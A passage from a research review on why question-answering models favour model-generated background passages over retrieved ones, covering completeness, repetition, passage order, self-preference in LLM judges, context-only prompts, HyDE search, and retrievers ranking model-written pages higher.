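| Llama 2 13B, Natural Questions | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Llama 2 13B, TriviaQA | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

On Natural Questions, Llama 2 13B followed finished passages about 4.1 times as often as retrieved ones. That ratio fell to 1.7 for passages cut at a sentence end, and cutting mid-sentence made little further difference. The reader therefore seems to respond to whether a passage completes its argument rather than whether its last sentence is whole. Word overlap with the question barely changed, from 0.19 to 0.17, so similarity can't explain most of the drop.

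Completeness doesn't explain the whole preference either. Both readers still favoured generated passages after the cuts, and the cuts had little effect for GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA.

The finished and cut passages also differed in content, because the model wrote them from different prompts. In the printed example about the Siegfried Line, the Allies' name for it, the Westwall, appears in both the first and last sentences of the finished passage, but only once in each cut version. Some of the apparent effect of completeness may therefore come from stating the answer twice. The team also tried to make the retrieved passages more complete, but couldn't separate the effect of completeness from that of other changes, such as length. The test shows that cutting generated passages weakens the preference for them, but not how much better the readers would do with whole retrieved passages.

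### How easy the answer is to find

A reader can extract a correct answer more easily from some passages than from others. Yu and colleagues tested this on questions for which both the retrieved and the generated passages contained a correct answer. Their specially trained reader answered 86.8% of these TriviaQA questions correctly from generated passages and 80.2% from retrieved ones.

One question in the study asks which city had Zeus as its patron god. The retrieved passage mentions Olympia only as the site of a sanctuary of Zeus where the ancient Olympic Games took place. The generated passage begins "Zeus was the patron god of the city of Olympia". A reader can copy the answer from the generated passage but has to infer it from the retrieved one.

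Generated passages had a smaller advantage over retrieved ones on the other question sets, scoring 66.7% against 63.3% on WebQ and 64.0% against 63.1% on Natural Questions. A second set of generated passages scored 58.7% on Natural Questions, below the retrieved ones. The reader normally received ten passages at once, and the answer may have appeared in more of the generated ones, so repetition as well as readability could have contributed to the TriviaQA gap.

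Form made much less difference in the experiment by Ross and colleagues, where the rewritten Wikipedia pages weren't paired with a deliberately false passage. When one program deleted about half of the words, the text was often incoherent, but the accuracy of Qwen 3.5 9B fell only from 81.3% with the original pages to 79.0%. With short summaries written for the question, accuracy was 80.8%, no better than with the original pages.

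These results suggest that a reader can use an awkward passage but often doesn't use it when a more convenient passage gives a different answer. This is supported by the sharp rise in scores when Li, Mao and colleagues rewrote true retrieved passages in the style of generated ones. However, their rewriting changed the passages in several ways at once, so it doesn't show which property contributed most to the rise.

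### Repetition

A hybrid system may give the reader ten generated passages instead of one. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, tested what happens when several documents make the same point. The dataset has 1,635 contentious yes-or-no questions, each with web documents on both sides. For 200 randomly chosen questions, Naphade gave each model up to ten documents that opposed its closed-book answer. The documents were distinct in one condition and paraphrases of a single document in the other.

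| Reader | Changed its answer: distinct documents | Documents needed | Changed its answer: paraphrases | Paraphrases needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 1.52 | 76.5% | 2.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 1.44 | 75.6% | 2.24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 1.27 | 69.8% | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 1.34 | 73.7% | 1.95 |

Paraphrases changed the models' answers more often than distinct documents did. In cases where the model changed its answer, though, it took more paraphrases than distinct documents on average.

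Naphade concludes that models treat repetition as if it were agreement between sources. The stronger claim, that paraphrases persuade models more than independent evidence does, is less certain. A typical question in the dataset has only about four or five documents on each side, so the test may often have run out of distinct documents, while a language model could produce as many paraphrases as were needed. It is safer to conclude that paraphrases of one document can be about as persuasive as documents from different sources, which is still a serious fault.

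Paraphrases had less influence when the model started with one document on each side. In that setup, Llama 3.1 70B gave more weight to distinct documents, although paraphrases sometimes still had more influence on smaller models. Asking the models to reason step by step shifted their probabilities by less than half a percentage point on average. But the prompt asked for this reasoning only after the model had answered, so the test is weak evidence about models that reason first.

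Models are also poor at reporting what influenced them. When Naphade asked Llama 3.1 70B which document's removal would affect its answer most, it was right for only 26% of questions, compared with about 11% for random guessing among about nine documents. Wan and colleagues similarly found that models' ratings of how convincing a paragraph was had little relation to its win rate. Asking a model why it followed a generated passage is therefore unlikely to reveal which property mattered.

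Schuster and colleagues isolated repetition more strictly by copying a table word for word, and found that repeating the text influenced models far more than adding a second source. With one table from each source, the models favoured a government body over a social media account. When the social media account's table appeared twice, all 13 models favoured that account instead, with an average shift of about 30 percentage points. When the table appeared once but was attributed to two social media accounts, the average shift was only about 6 points, and the models still favoured the government body.

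Clear information about where each report came from can greatly affect a model's choices. Zhang and colleagues described the origin of every report in their scenarios. Repeating a report changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by only 2.0 points, and having another person pass on the same report changed them by 5.7 points. When the second person's report was instead based on a separate observation, the choices changed by a further 58.7 points. This further change was 75.0 points for GPT-5.4 and 42.3 for GPT-6 Sol.

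A language model tends to repeat itself, so several passages from one model are more like paraphrases than independent reports. A reader that treats them as separate sources counts the same claim several times. Yu and colleagues' clustering method can make this harder to notice, because a false answer may then appear in passages that look different.

### Order

The order of the passages also affects the answer, but not in the same way for every model. Naphade found that models were more likely to keep their closed-book answer when the document supporting it came first. For Llama 3.1 70B, the difference was 3.5%, much smaller than the order effect Wang and colleagues found in their test with two nearly identical statements.

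In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, passage order shifted the choices of two models in opposite directions, Qwen3.5-27B by 43.7 points and InternVL3.5-14B by 39.4 points. It made almost no difference to GPT-6 Sol or Kimi-K2.6. Putting the retrieved passage first may help one model and harm another, so a designer would have to test the particular model.

### How training shapes these habits

A model's response to these properties can change during training. *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein, 2026) tracks this change through the later stages of training in four Llama and OLMo models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In two of its three test sets, the passages contradicted real-world facts, and an answer counted as correct if it followed the passage.

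The team scored each property by how well it separated passages that the model followed from those it didn't. The score, called AUROC, is the chance that a random followed passage has a higher value of the property than a random passage the model didn't follow. A score of 0.5 means the property has no relationship to whether the model follows a passage.

The first of these stages, supervised fine-tuning, trains a model on instructions and suitable responses. It made all four models more inclined to follow passages that shared words with the question, were fluent and short. In the model the team trained themselves, these preferences grew stronger but accuracy didn't improve. Wangsajaya and colleagues conclude that the model learns to use such properties as a shortcut for deciding whether to rely on a passage.

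The next stage trains a model on pairs of responses, one marked as better than the other. It largely removed the new habits in Llama 3.2 1B but strengthened the preference for word overlap in Llama 3.1 8B. In the 8B model's training data, the better responses shared more words with the prompt than the worse ones did (average similarity 0.192 against 0.161). The gap was much smaller in the 1B model's data (0.158 against 0.150). The training data is therefore a plausible cause of the difference, but the models also differed in size, and the pattern was less consistent on the third test set, which consisted of claims to check.

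These experiments measured when a model follows a single passage, not how it chooses between two. But supervised fine-tuning shifted all four models in the same direction, which is one reason different readers might share the same preference. The results also suggest that developers could reduce this preference.

### Changing the town in the railway passage

Suppose someone replaces "Marlby" with "Corrand" throughout the generated railway passage. The passage now gives the correct answer. Its first sentence names neither town, so it still shares eight of 21 words with the question. The passage is just as complete, and the answer is just as easy to find. Ten paraphrases would repeat the town's name equally often whether it was right or wrong, and moving the passage to the top of the prompt would not make it more or less true.

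These properties can still be useful clues in ordinary documents. Suppose 60% of the documents that answer a question closely match its wording, but only 10% of the others do. A close match then multiplies the odds that a document contains the answer by six. Nobody wrote these documents for this question, so the match gives some information about their contents.

A generated passage matches the question because the prompt asked the model to write about it. If 95% of such passages restate the question, regardless of whether their answers are right, a close match doesn't change the odds that the answer is correct. Matching the question is a reasonable basis for choosing among search results, but a reader that also relies on it for generated passages is using a clue that doesn't help there. To tell the Marlby version from the Corrand version, the reader would need other evidence about the railway,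 such as the retrieved passage or any knowledge stored in its weights.

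## Own text, own belief or any model's text: what the preference is for

When a model follows its own passage about Marlby, the reason may be that the passage supports an answer the model was already likely to give. The model may also be responding to its own wording, or to a style common to language models, whichever of them wrote the passage.

These explanations predict different results if the passage has a different author or names a different town. In the table, the reading model's weights favour Marlby, and the retrieved passage always names Corrand.

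| Passage shown beside the retrieved one | If agreement with belief matters | If own wording matters | If model prose in general matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model's passage naming Marlby | Strong influence | Weak influence | Strong influence |
| The reader's own passage, written on instruction to name a third town | Weak influence | Strong influence | Strong influence |
| A person's passage naming Marlby | Strong influence | Weak influence | Weak influence |

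All three explanations predict that a passage will strongly influence the reader if the reader wrote it freely, so an experiment that uses only such passages can't distinguish between the explanations.

### Agreement with the closed-book answer

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, tested how firmly models keep to their own answers. They asked eight models questions without any documents and had each model write a background text supporting its answer. They then picked a different answer of the same type and had ChatGPT write a passage arguing for it. For instance, if a model had named Demis Hassabis as chief scientist of Google DeepMind, the opposing passage might argue that it was Jeff Dean.

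The team kept a question only if each passage clearly supported its answer. They also showed each model only the passage it had written to defend its answer, and dropped the question if the model then answered differently. On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, GPT-4 changed its answer on 3.9% of questions and Vicuna 33B on 16.6%.

In the main test, the model chose between its original answer, the opposing answer and "uncertain". The table shows how often it kept its original answer on PopQA, as a percentage of the cases where it chose one of the two answers.

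| Reader | Two opposing passages only | One supporting, two opposing | One of each | Two supporting, one opposing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.9 | 50.3 | 65.4 | 91.0 |
| ChatGPT | 3.7 | 30.0 | 43.0 | 86.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.0 | 21.6 | 58.4 | 72.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.6 | 34.6 | 58.4 | 83.7 |

The models nearly always gave up their closed-book answers when every passage contradicted those answers. They kept them far more often once a single passage supported them, a tendency Xie and colleagues call confirmation bias.

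That comparison overstates the bias. Even a reader with no prior beliefs would choose the original answer more often once a passage supported it, and would split evenly between the two answers if their passages were equally good. The excess over 50% is a better measure. It is about 15 points for GPT-4 (12 in another of the study's tables) and 8 for the two Llama models, while ChatGPT was 7 points below 50%.

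ChatGPT's result is especially useful because ChatGPT wrote both of the passages it read. Their wording was similar, and they differed mainly in whether they agreed with its closed-book answer. ChatGPT did not favor the passage that agreed. On a second set, of true-or-false questions that need several steps of reasoning, it split exactly evenly between the two. The other models each read one passage of their own and one by ChatGPT, so a preference for their own wording could explain some of their excess.

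The opposing passages may also have been more persuasive, because ChatGPT wrote them to argue for an answer. One claims that Néma is the capital of the Kingdom of France and cites the French government's official website as proof.

Belief does seem to matter when it is firm. GPT-4 kept its answer about 80% of the time on questions about the most popular subjects, which probably appeared most often in its training data. GPT-4 also wrote the supporting passages on obscure subjects, so a preference for its own wording can't easily explain why it kept its answer more often on popular ones.

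Models had seemed much more resistant to opposing text in earlier experiments, in which researchers made that text by replacing only the name of the answer. When Xie and colleagues repeated this method, one of their texts described London as the capital of the USA but still mentioned the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C." Leftover details like this probably helped the models reject such texts, and a false passage that is coherent throughout doesn't contain them.

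### Conflicts without a matching belief

In *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, Tan and colleagues used real conflicts between generated and retrieved passages, and tried to rule out that the reader model prefers a passage because it agrees with what the model already believes. They kept only questions where the model's answer without any passage differed from both passages' answers. When GPT-4 read its own passages, this left 342 of the 763 questions from the Natural Questions dataset on which only the retrieved passage was right.

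DiffGR hardly changed after the filter, though it should have dropped towards zero if agreement with the closed-book answer caused the preference for generated passages. In the four pairings of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B as reader and generator, DiffGR ranged from 0.42 to 0.66 before the filter and from 0.40 to 0.68 after it. For GPT-4 with its own passages, it fell from about 0.62 to 0.56. The readers gave their closed-book answers on less than 4% of the remaining questions. Tan and colleagues conclude that confirmation bias is not the main cause of the preference.

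The filter rules out agreement with a model's first choice, but a single closed-book answer doesn't show how probable the model finds the other answers. Suppose a model's closed-book probabilities are 0.36 for a third town, Tarrow, 0.34 for Marlby and 0.05 for Corrand. With greedy decoding, the model answers "Tarrow", so the question passes the filter. But Marlby is still almost seven times as probable as Corrand, and that could affect which of the two passages the model chooses.

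Such cases may be common in the filtered set. On every question there, the reader gave one answer from its own passage and another when asked directly, as one would expect of an undecided model. A stricter test would record the probability the reader gives each passage's answer before reading either passage, and compare only conflicts where those probabilities are equal.

The filtered results for all 16 reader-generator pairs also show how much the author of the passage matters. The table gives DiffGR on Natural Questions.

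| Reader | GPT-4's passages | GPT-3.5's passages | Llama 2 13B's passages | Llama 2 7B's passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

Every score is positive, so all four readers favoured generated passages, whichever model wrote them. The scores average 0.57 for a reader's own passages and 0.47 for those of other models. The readers' extra preference for their own text is therefore much smaller than their general preference for generated text.

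The preference is also not very specific to the reader's own text. Llama 2 13B followed Llama 2 7B's passages almost as much as its own, and Llama 2 7B followed Llama 2 13B's passages more than its own. On TriviaQA, both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B followed Llama 2 7B's passages more than their own. Each pair of models has its own set of questions, because whether there is a conflict depends on both models. Small differences between scores therefore mean little.

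### Recognition and familiarity

Most research on whether models favour their own text has them judge responses rather than read a text to find an answer. The model sees two responses and picks the one it considers better. Self-preference means favouring its own response over others that people consider equally good. One possible cause is self-recognition, the model's ability to tell its own output from other text.

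Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarise 1,000 news articles from each of two collections. They then showed each model its own summary next to one by a person or another model. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models also tended to choose their own summary when asked which was better.

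The team then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. With examples from 500 articles, both became more than 90% accurate. Across the trained versions, self-preference rose roughly linearly with self-recognition.

This doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference, as Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge. In a more direct test, they labelled each summary with its author and then swapped the labels. On one of the two collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary now labelled as their own. The swap made no clear difference on the other collection, or for Llama 2 on either. Responding to a name also doesn't show that a model recognises its own writing without a label, and a hybrid system's prompt normally doesn't name the author of a passage.

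The evidence for self-recognition is also mixed. Żatuchin cites later studies by Davidson and colleagues (2024) and Bai and colleagues (2025) that found no consistent self-recognition across ten models.

Familiarity is a simpler explanation, because a model may favour predictable text without detecting who wrote it. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, first measured self-preference against human votes on pairs of chatbot responses:

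bias = *P*(judge picks its own response | people prefer it) − *P*(judge picks the other response | people prefer it).

GPT-4 had the highest bias score of eight models. It agreed with people on 1,852 of the 1,960 pairs in which people preferred GPT-4's response, but on only 118 of the 278 in which they preferred the other one. The score is the difference between these two rates, 0.945 − 0.425 = 0.52. Part of this may not be self-preference. People preferred GPT-4's response in 88% of the pairs, so a judge that responded to general quality would often have preferred it in the other 12% too.

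Wataoka and colleagues then compared votes with perplexity in open-weight models. Most of the models favoured the response with lower perplexity, and several did so more strongly than people did. In four of the six models tested for this, the pattern was about the same whether or not one of the responses was the judge's own. A model may therefore favour its own text only because it finds that text very predictable, and text by similar models would be almost as predictable. That would fit the results for the two Llama 2 models in Tan and colleagues' experiment.

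The team couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4, so this test excludes the model with the strongest measured bias. Low perplexity may also correlate with other qualities that influence a judge, such as clarity.

### Self-preference or poor judgement?

A model that can't solve a maths problem may also be unable to tell that its own solution is wrong. If it chooses that solution over a correct one, the reason could be poor judgement rather than a preference for its own text. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) presents a control for this.

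They started with questions on which the judge's own response was worse than a rival's, and measured the probability that the judge voted for its own response anyway. They then replaced that response with one by another model that had also lost to the rival, and measured again. The difference is the part that depends on the response being the judge's own:

*Δ* = *P*(vote for own inferior response) − *P*(vote for another model's inferior response).

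Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong solutions to maths problems an average probability of 54.1%, which was 20.0 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong solutions. Llama 3.2 3B gave its own wrong solutions an average of 30.6%, which was 5.1 points less than it gave other models' solutions.

Over 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference in the original measurements. This figure overstates the correction, because the original measurements count every vote a judge casts for its own inferior response as self-preference. A judge that chose at random would show 50% self-preference, and the control would remove all of it. The percentage points that remain after the control are more informative, and they are sometimes large. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, 19.3 points remained for Qwen2.5-72B and 23.3 for Llama 3.3 70B.

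Roytburg and colleagues also repeated the news summary experiment. This time, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for their own worse summaries than for other models' worse ones. GPT-5 had decided which summaries were worse, so this doesn't straightforwardly reverse the 2024 result. But it makes that result a weak basis for claims about how the same models treat background passages.

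Other corrections support the same conclusion. According to Żatuchin, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that strong judges' preference for their own responses to checkable questions is mostly justified, because those responses are right. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), rewriting both responses in the same style reduced self-preference on open-ended tasks by a third to a half. He also cites a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues in which eight of 20 judges favoured their own responses and nine favoured other models'.

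The filtered conflicts allow the same control for background passages. GPT-4 followed its own false passages only about 4 percentage points more often than Llama 2 7B's. The difference was somewhat larger for how often it followed the correct retrieved passage, which was on 18.7% of questions when the false passage was its own and 26.4% when it was Llama 2 7B's. By either measure, most of GPT-4's tendency to follow a false passage remained when another model had written it.

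### A taste that models share

*AI-AI Bias* (Laurito et al., 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) tested whether five models preferred text written by models. As Żatuchin describes the experiment, the models wrote descriptions of products, scientific papers and films, then chose between a model's description and a person's description of the same item. If each model mainly preferred its own prose, a text that one model favoured should have done worse with the others, but the experiment did not find this pattern.

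Models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human-written ones 77% to 95% of the time, depending on the model, but people chose them only 36% of the time. For GPT-3.5's descriptions, the figures were 55% to 76% for models and 29% for people. The models therefore share a preference for model-written text that people don't have.

Żatuchin reanalysed the results to see whether models also favoured their own descriptions beyond this shared taste. His model of the data is

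*yᵢⱼ* = *μ* + *aᵢ* + *bⱼ* + *γ*[*i* = *j*] + *eᵢⱼ*.

Here *yᵢⱼ* is how often model *j* chose model *i*'s text over the human text, and *μ* is the overall level. The term *aᵢ* measures how attractive model *i*'s text is to all choosers, and *bⱼ* measures how much model *j* favours model-written text, whichever model wrote it. The own-model premium *γ* applies only when a model judges its own text, and *eᵢⱼ* is the residual. When every model judges every model's text, *γ* equals the average score for own text minus the average score for other models' text.

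A measure of self-preference has to correct for how attractive the text is, because a model may choose its own text more often just because that text is more attractive. In an invented case with two models, model A chooses its own descriptions 80% of the time and model B's 60% of the time, while B chooses A's descriptions 70% of the time and its own 50% of the time. Both models choose A's descriptions more often because they are more attractive. The average is 65% for a model's own text and 65% for the other model's text, so the premium for own text is zero.

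Across all three kinds of item, the premium was 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). To test whether this could be chance, Żatuchin reassigned which chooser counted as "own" for each author in all 120 possible ways. Seventeen of these assignments, including the true one, gave a premium at least as large as the observed premium, so *p* = 0.14. The premium was largest for films, at 5.4 points, but that was not statistically significant either.

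The test had a 97% chance of detecting a true premium of five points, so the result is good evidence against a large premium in these five models. It can't rule out a premium of two or three points, and it provides no evidence about models released after 2024.

Żatuchin declares a business interest. He runs Rankfor.AI, which sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands. If models have the same preferences, one text can appeal to all of them, so the question matters to the company's customers. His calculations use the public counts from the original experiment, so other researchers can repeat them.

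He got a different result when he applied the same method to Tan and colleagues' unfiltered scores. The own-model premium was 0.148, larger than under any of the other 23 assignments of the four models (*p* = 0.042). Because DiffGR runs from −1 to 1, this means that readers that followed one of the two passages chose the generated one about 7.4 percentage points more often when it came from their own model than when it came from another. That is still several times the premium for descriptions.

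Those scores don't show whether a model prefers a passage because it wrote it or because it already believes the answer. A model's own passage usually repeats an answer its weights favour, whereas the two product descriptions draw on the same facts. Related models may also share both errors and phrasing. In the unfiltered scores, DiffGR averaged 0.555 when reader and generator were different models from the same family and 0.393 when they came from different families.

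The filtered table is a partial check. The premium in it shrinks to about 0.10. Treating each Llama 2 model's passages as the other's own would give a slightly larger premium, so *p* rises to 2/24, or 0.083. We would expect the premium to shrink if agreement with belief accounted for part of the original figure, but four models are too few to settle this, and the filter leaves half-beliefs in place.

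### Rewriting a passage and writing one freely

When a model rewrites a human passage, it changes the wording but keeps the facts, so researchers can test whether it prefers its own wording with little interference from its beliefs. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B this way. When both passages contained the correct answer, neither model showed a general preference for its own version, and Llama 2 leaned towards the human one.

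The rewritten passages were also more predictable than the originals. On Natural Questions, GPT-2's average perplexity was 24.7 on GPT-3.5's versions, 19.4 on Llama 2's and 36.1 on the human passages. Low perplexity therefore wasn't enough to make a reader prefer a passage, although GPT-2's perplexities may differ from the readers' own.

The same models did favour model-written text when they rated its quality from 1 to 5. GPT-3.5 gave the human passages from Natural Questions an average of 4.00, its own versions 4.13 and Llama 2's versions 4.19. Llama 2 gave the human passages 3.70, GPT-3.5's versions 3.91 and its own 3.94. Both models rated Llama 2's versions highest, which suggests a shared preference more than a bias towards their own text.

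When Chen and colleagues instead asked how suitable each passage was for answering the question, GPT-3.5 no longer rated the model-written passages significantly higher. Llama 2 still did, and on Natural Questions it rated its own versions 0.56 points above the human ones. So a bias in judging prose doesn't necessarily affect how a model chooses a source for an answer.

Chen and colleagues' readers also usually followed a true human passage over their own false paraphrase, which is strong evidence that their own wording doesn't override everything else. But a paraphrase with a wrong answer inserted resembles the text about London and the Washington Monument. The rest of the paraphrase may still have pointed to the right answer, which would have made the human passage more coherent.

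When both passages contained a false answer, the readers followed their own version 63% to 68% of the time on Natural Questions, but only 50% to 58% of the time on MS MARCO. So a model's own text may have some influence when neither answer is true. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording, because the models had also made up the false answers, and a model may find its own answer plausible.

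These paraphrases and Tan and colleagues' freely written passages were both in the model's own wording, so wording is unlikely to explain why the two teams got opposite results. Content is a more likely cause. When a model writes freely, a false answer is likely to be one that its weights already favour, and the rest of the passage is likely to fit that answer.

A model may also prefer a passage simply because it was written for the question. In Chen and colleagues' small extra test, GPT-3.5 strongly preferred passages written from a question and its correct answer, although it had shown no comparable preference for its paraphrases. Both passages in each pair gave the correct answer, so a difference in belief can't explain the change. But Llama 2 had no consistent preference for such passages, so the effect doesn't hold for all models.

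Ross and colleagues found no consistent preference for text by related models when they compared rewritten Wikipedia pages. Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B rewrote the pages, and two of the readers were smaller models from the same families. Gemma 3 12B answered 80.7% of questions correctly with Llama's paraphrases and 79.4% with Gemma's. Llama 3.1 8B scored 79.8% with both. Both readers did better with Gemma's summaries than with Llama's, probably because Gemma's kept the answer more often (97.8% of the time against 94.4%). These scores measure only how well the readers could use each text, since the readers never had to choose between texts by different models.

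A cleaner experiment would have several models write passages of the same form for the same question. Some passages would name the answer the reader model would give without a passage, and others would name a different answer. Each reader would then choose between passages that differed only in author or only in whether they agreed with its own answer. None of these studies did this. The closest result is ChatGPT's 43% when it had written both passages, which comes from a single 2023 model.

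## How self-written text causes wrong answers in working systems

Model-written text can enter a question-answering system at several points. The model may write a passage into the prompt used to answer the question, or write one only to guide a search. The search may return web pages that a model wrote. An agent, which is a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, may work from notes it wrote earlier. Experiments have measured the harm from false text in prompts, document collections and agents' notes. It is less certain whether search systems add to the harm by ranking model-written pages higher, or how often self-written passages mislead because they are out of date.

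### Instructions to answer only from the context

Retrieval systems often prompt the model to answer from the supplied text, not from memory. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) measured how closely a model follows this instruction, using a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024. The prompt required the model to answer "based ONLY on the provided context" and to reply "Not enough information" if the context was insufficient.

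The test had 37 distinct questions, mostly about well-known subjects such as the Eiffel Tower. Each condition had 147 runs, including repeats of the same questions.

| What the model read | Correct | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Three passages found for the question | 77.6% | 12.2% |
| Nothing, with an instruction to use its own knowledge | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| Three true passages on other topics | 0.0% | 100.0% |

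The model could answer most of the questions from memory, but it never did so when the passages were irrelevant or when the search for relevant passages failed. Asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, it answered "San Francisco 49ers" without passages and "Not enough information" with them.

Fasolino also falsified the relevant passages by swapping names, changing numbers or inserting words such as "never". Of the answers that were correct with the original passages, 35.7% were no longer correct after one passage was altered, and 72.0% after all three were. With three altered passages, the model abstained in 62.9% of runs and repeated a planted name, number or negation in 15.2%, and some answers did both. These rates come from partly different questions, because the program could alter a passage only if it found a suitable word in it.

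Fasolino concludes that under this instruction the context replaces the model's own knowledge instead of competing with it. If that also holds for self-written passages, putting a fabrication under the heading "context" stops the reader from using a correct answer in its weights. The option to abstain would help little, because a self-written passage usually contains an answer and so appears sufficient.

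The experiment doesn't prove this, because the reader had written none of the passages. Abstaining on irrelevant passages also followed the prompt's instructions, so it is better evidence of instruction-following than of trust. The generate-then-read prompt, "Refer to the passage below", is milder, and under it the model can still use what it knows. Fasolino's edits also sometimes left contradictions that revealed the change, such as "Madrid, Germany".

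Telling a model who wrote a passage also affects how the model cites it. In *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, researchers told three models who had written each source document. This changed the quality of the models' citations by 3% to 18%, and the models could favour documents labelled as human-written. The experiment did not measure whether the answers were right.

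### Inventing a passage to find a real one

Some systems use a self-written passage only for searching, which makes its errors less dangerous. Retrievers such as Contriever convert the question and each document into vectors, or lists of numbers, and compare them. But a short question may not closely resemble the text that answers it. Developers can train a retriever to match the two, but this requires many questions paired with relevant documents, which they often don't have.

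Gao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels*, proposed hypothetical document embeddings, or HyDE, as a way round the problem. A language model writes one or more passages that answer the question, and the system searches for real documents that resemble them. If the model writes *N* passages *d*₁ to *d*ₙ for the question *q*, and *f* is the function that turns text into a vector, the search vector is

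*v* = [*f*(*d*₁) + … + *f*(*d*ₙ) + *f*(*q*)] / (*N* + 1).

The system compares *v* with each document's vector by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. It passes the documents with the highest totals to the reader, which doesn't need to receive the invented passages.

Gao and colleagues expect false details to do little harm because the vector can hold the general content of a passage but not every detail. An invented example with three numbers per vector shows how this can work and how it can fail. The numbers measure how much a text is about building locomotives, about Marlby, and about Corrand, in that order. The question has the vector (1, 0, 0), and a false passage about the Marlby works has (0.8, 0.6, 0). Their average is (0.9, 0.3, 0).

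| Real document | Vector | Match with the false passage alone | Match with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| History of the works at Corrand | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Guide to Marlby station | (0.28, 0.96, 0) | 0.80 | 0.54 |

Searching with the false passage alone would return the station guide. Adding the question gives more weight to locomotives, so the search returns the right document. Even when the search fails, the reader gets a real but unhelpful document, which is less harmful than a false answer.

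In tests on two sets of web searches, HyDE raised Contriever's nDCG@10 scores from 44.5 to 61.3 and from 42.1 to 57.9 when the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT wrote the passages. This score is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. With an 11-billion-parameter model, the scores rose only to 48.9 and 52.9, so the quality of the invented text matters. The tests measured the whole method and didn't isolate the effect of false details.

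### Does HyDE depend on what the model already knows?

If the model already knows the answer, the "hypothetical" passage may repeat what the real document says, which makes the document much easier to find. In *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025) called this knowledge leakage and tested for it on three fact-checking datasets. They used HyDE and a similar method, Query2doc, which adds the generated text to a keyword search.

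A claim counted as matched if GPT-4o-mini judged that at least one sentence in the generated text followed from the evidence human annotators had identified. The table shows recall, the percentage of the needed evidence that appeared in the first five results, when GPT-4o-mini also wrote the text.

| Method and claims | Search without generated text | With generated text: all claims | Matched claims | Unmatched claims |
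|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyDE, FEVER | 26.8 | 37.3 | 40.0 | 23.4 |
| HyDE, SciFact | 55.1 | 61.2 | 68.4 | 50.8 |
| Query2doc, FEVER | 31.0 | 36.4 | 40.5 | 23.8 |
| Query2doc, SciFact | 51.2 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 45.9 |

With HyDE, 83.5% of the FEVER claims and 59.1% of the SciFact claims were matched. Recall was lower on the unmatched claims than it was for an ordinary search across all claims. The other six generators followed a similar pattern, with a few exceptions. Yoon and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks may overstate how well these methods work on obscure or new subjects.

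The warning is reasonable, but the comparison doesn't show that generated text made the search worse for unmatched claims. The first column covers all claims, and evidence for unmatched claims may be harder to find with any method. A fairer test would compare the two searches on unmatched claims alone. A match shows only that the model could state the evidence, not that it had trained on the benchmark. HyDE may help users least with questions the model knows little about, which are often the ones that most need a search.

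### Model-written pages in search rankings

Once people publish model-written text, a search system can return it like any other document. *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested whether retrievers rank such text higher than human text with the same meaning. The researchers used Llama 2 to rewrite every scientific abstract in SciFact and every document in a set of Wikipedia passages for Natural Questions. Retrievers then searched the originals and the rewritten versions together.

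The retrievers that compare vectors tended to rank the rewritten versions higher, which Dai and colleagues call source bias. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) reproduced this result and then tested retrievers at earlier stages of training. The table shows how well each retriever placed a relevant document first when only the human-written documents, or only the rewritten ones, count as relevant.

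| Retriever | SciFact: human | SciFact: rewritten | Natural Questions: human | Natural Questions: rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANCE | 15.3 | 24.7 | 22.2 | 29.1 |
| TAS-B | 20.0 | 31.7 | 25.7 | 27.6 |
| Contriever, after training on MS MARCO | 24.0 | 31.0 | 25.9 | 32.5 |
| Contriever, before that training | 27.7 | 22.7 | 23.5 | 19.6 |

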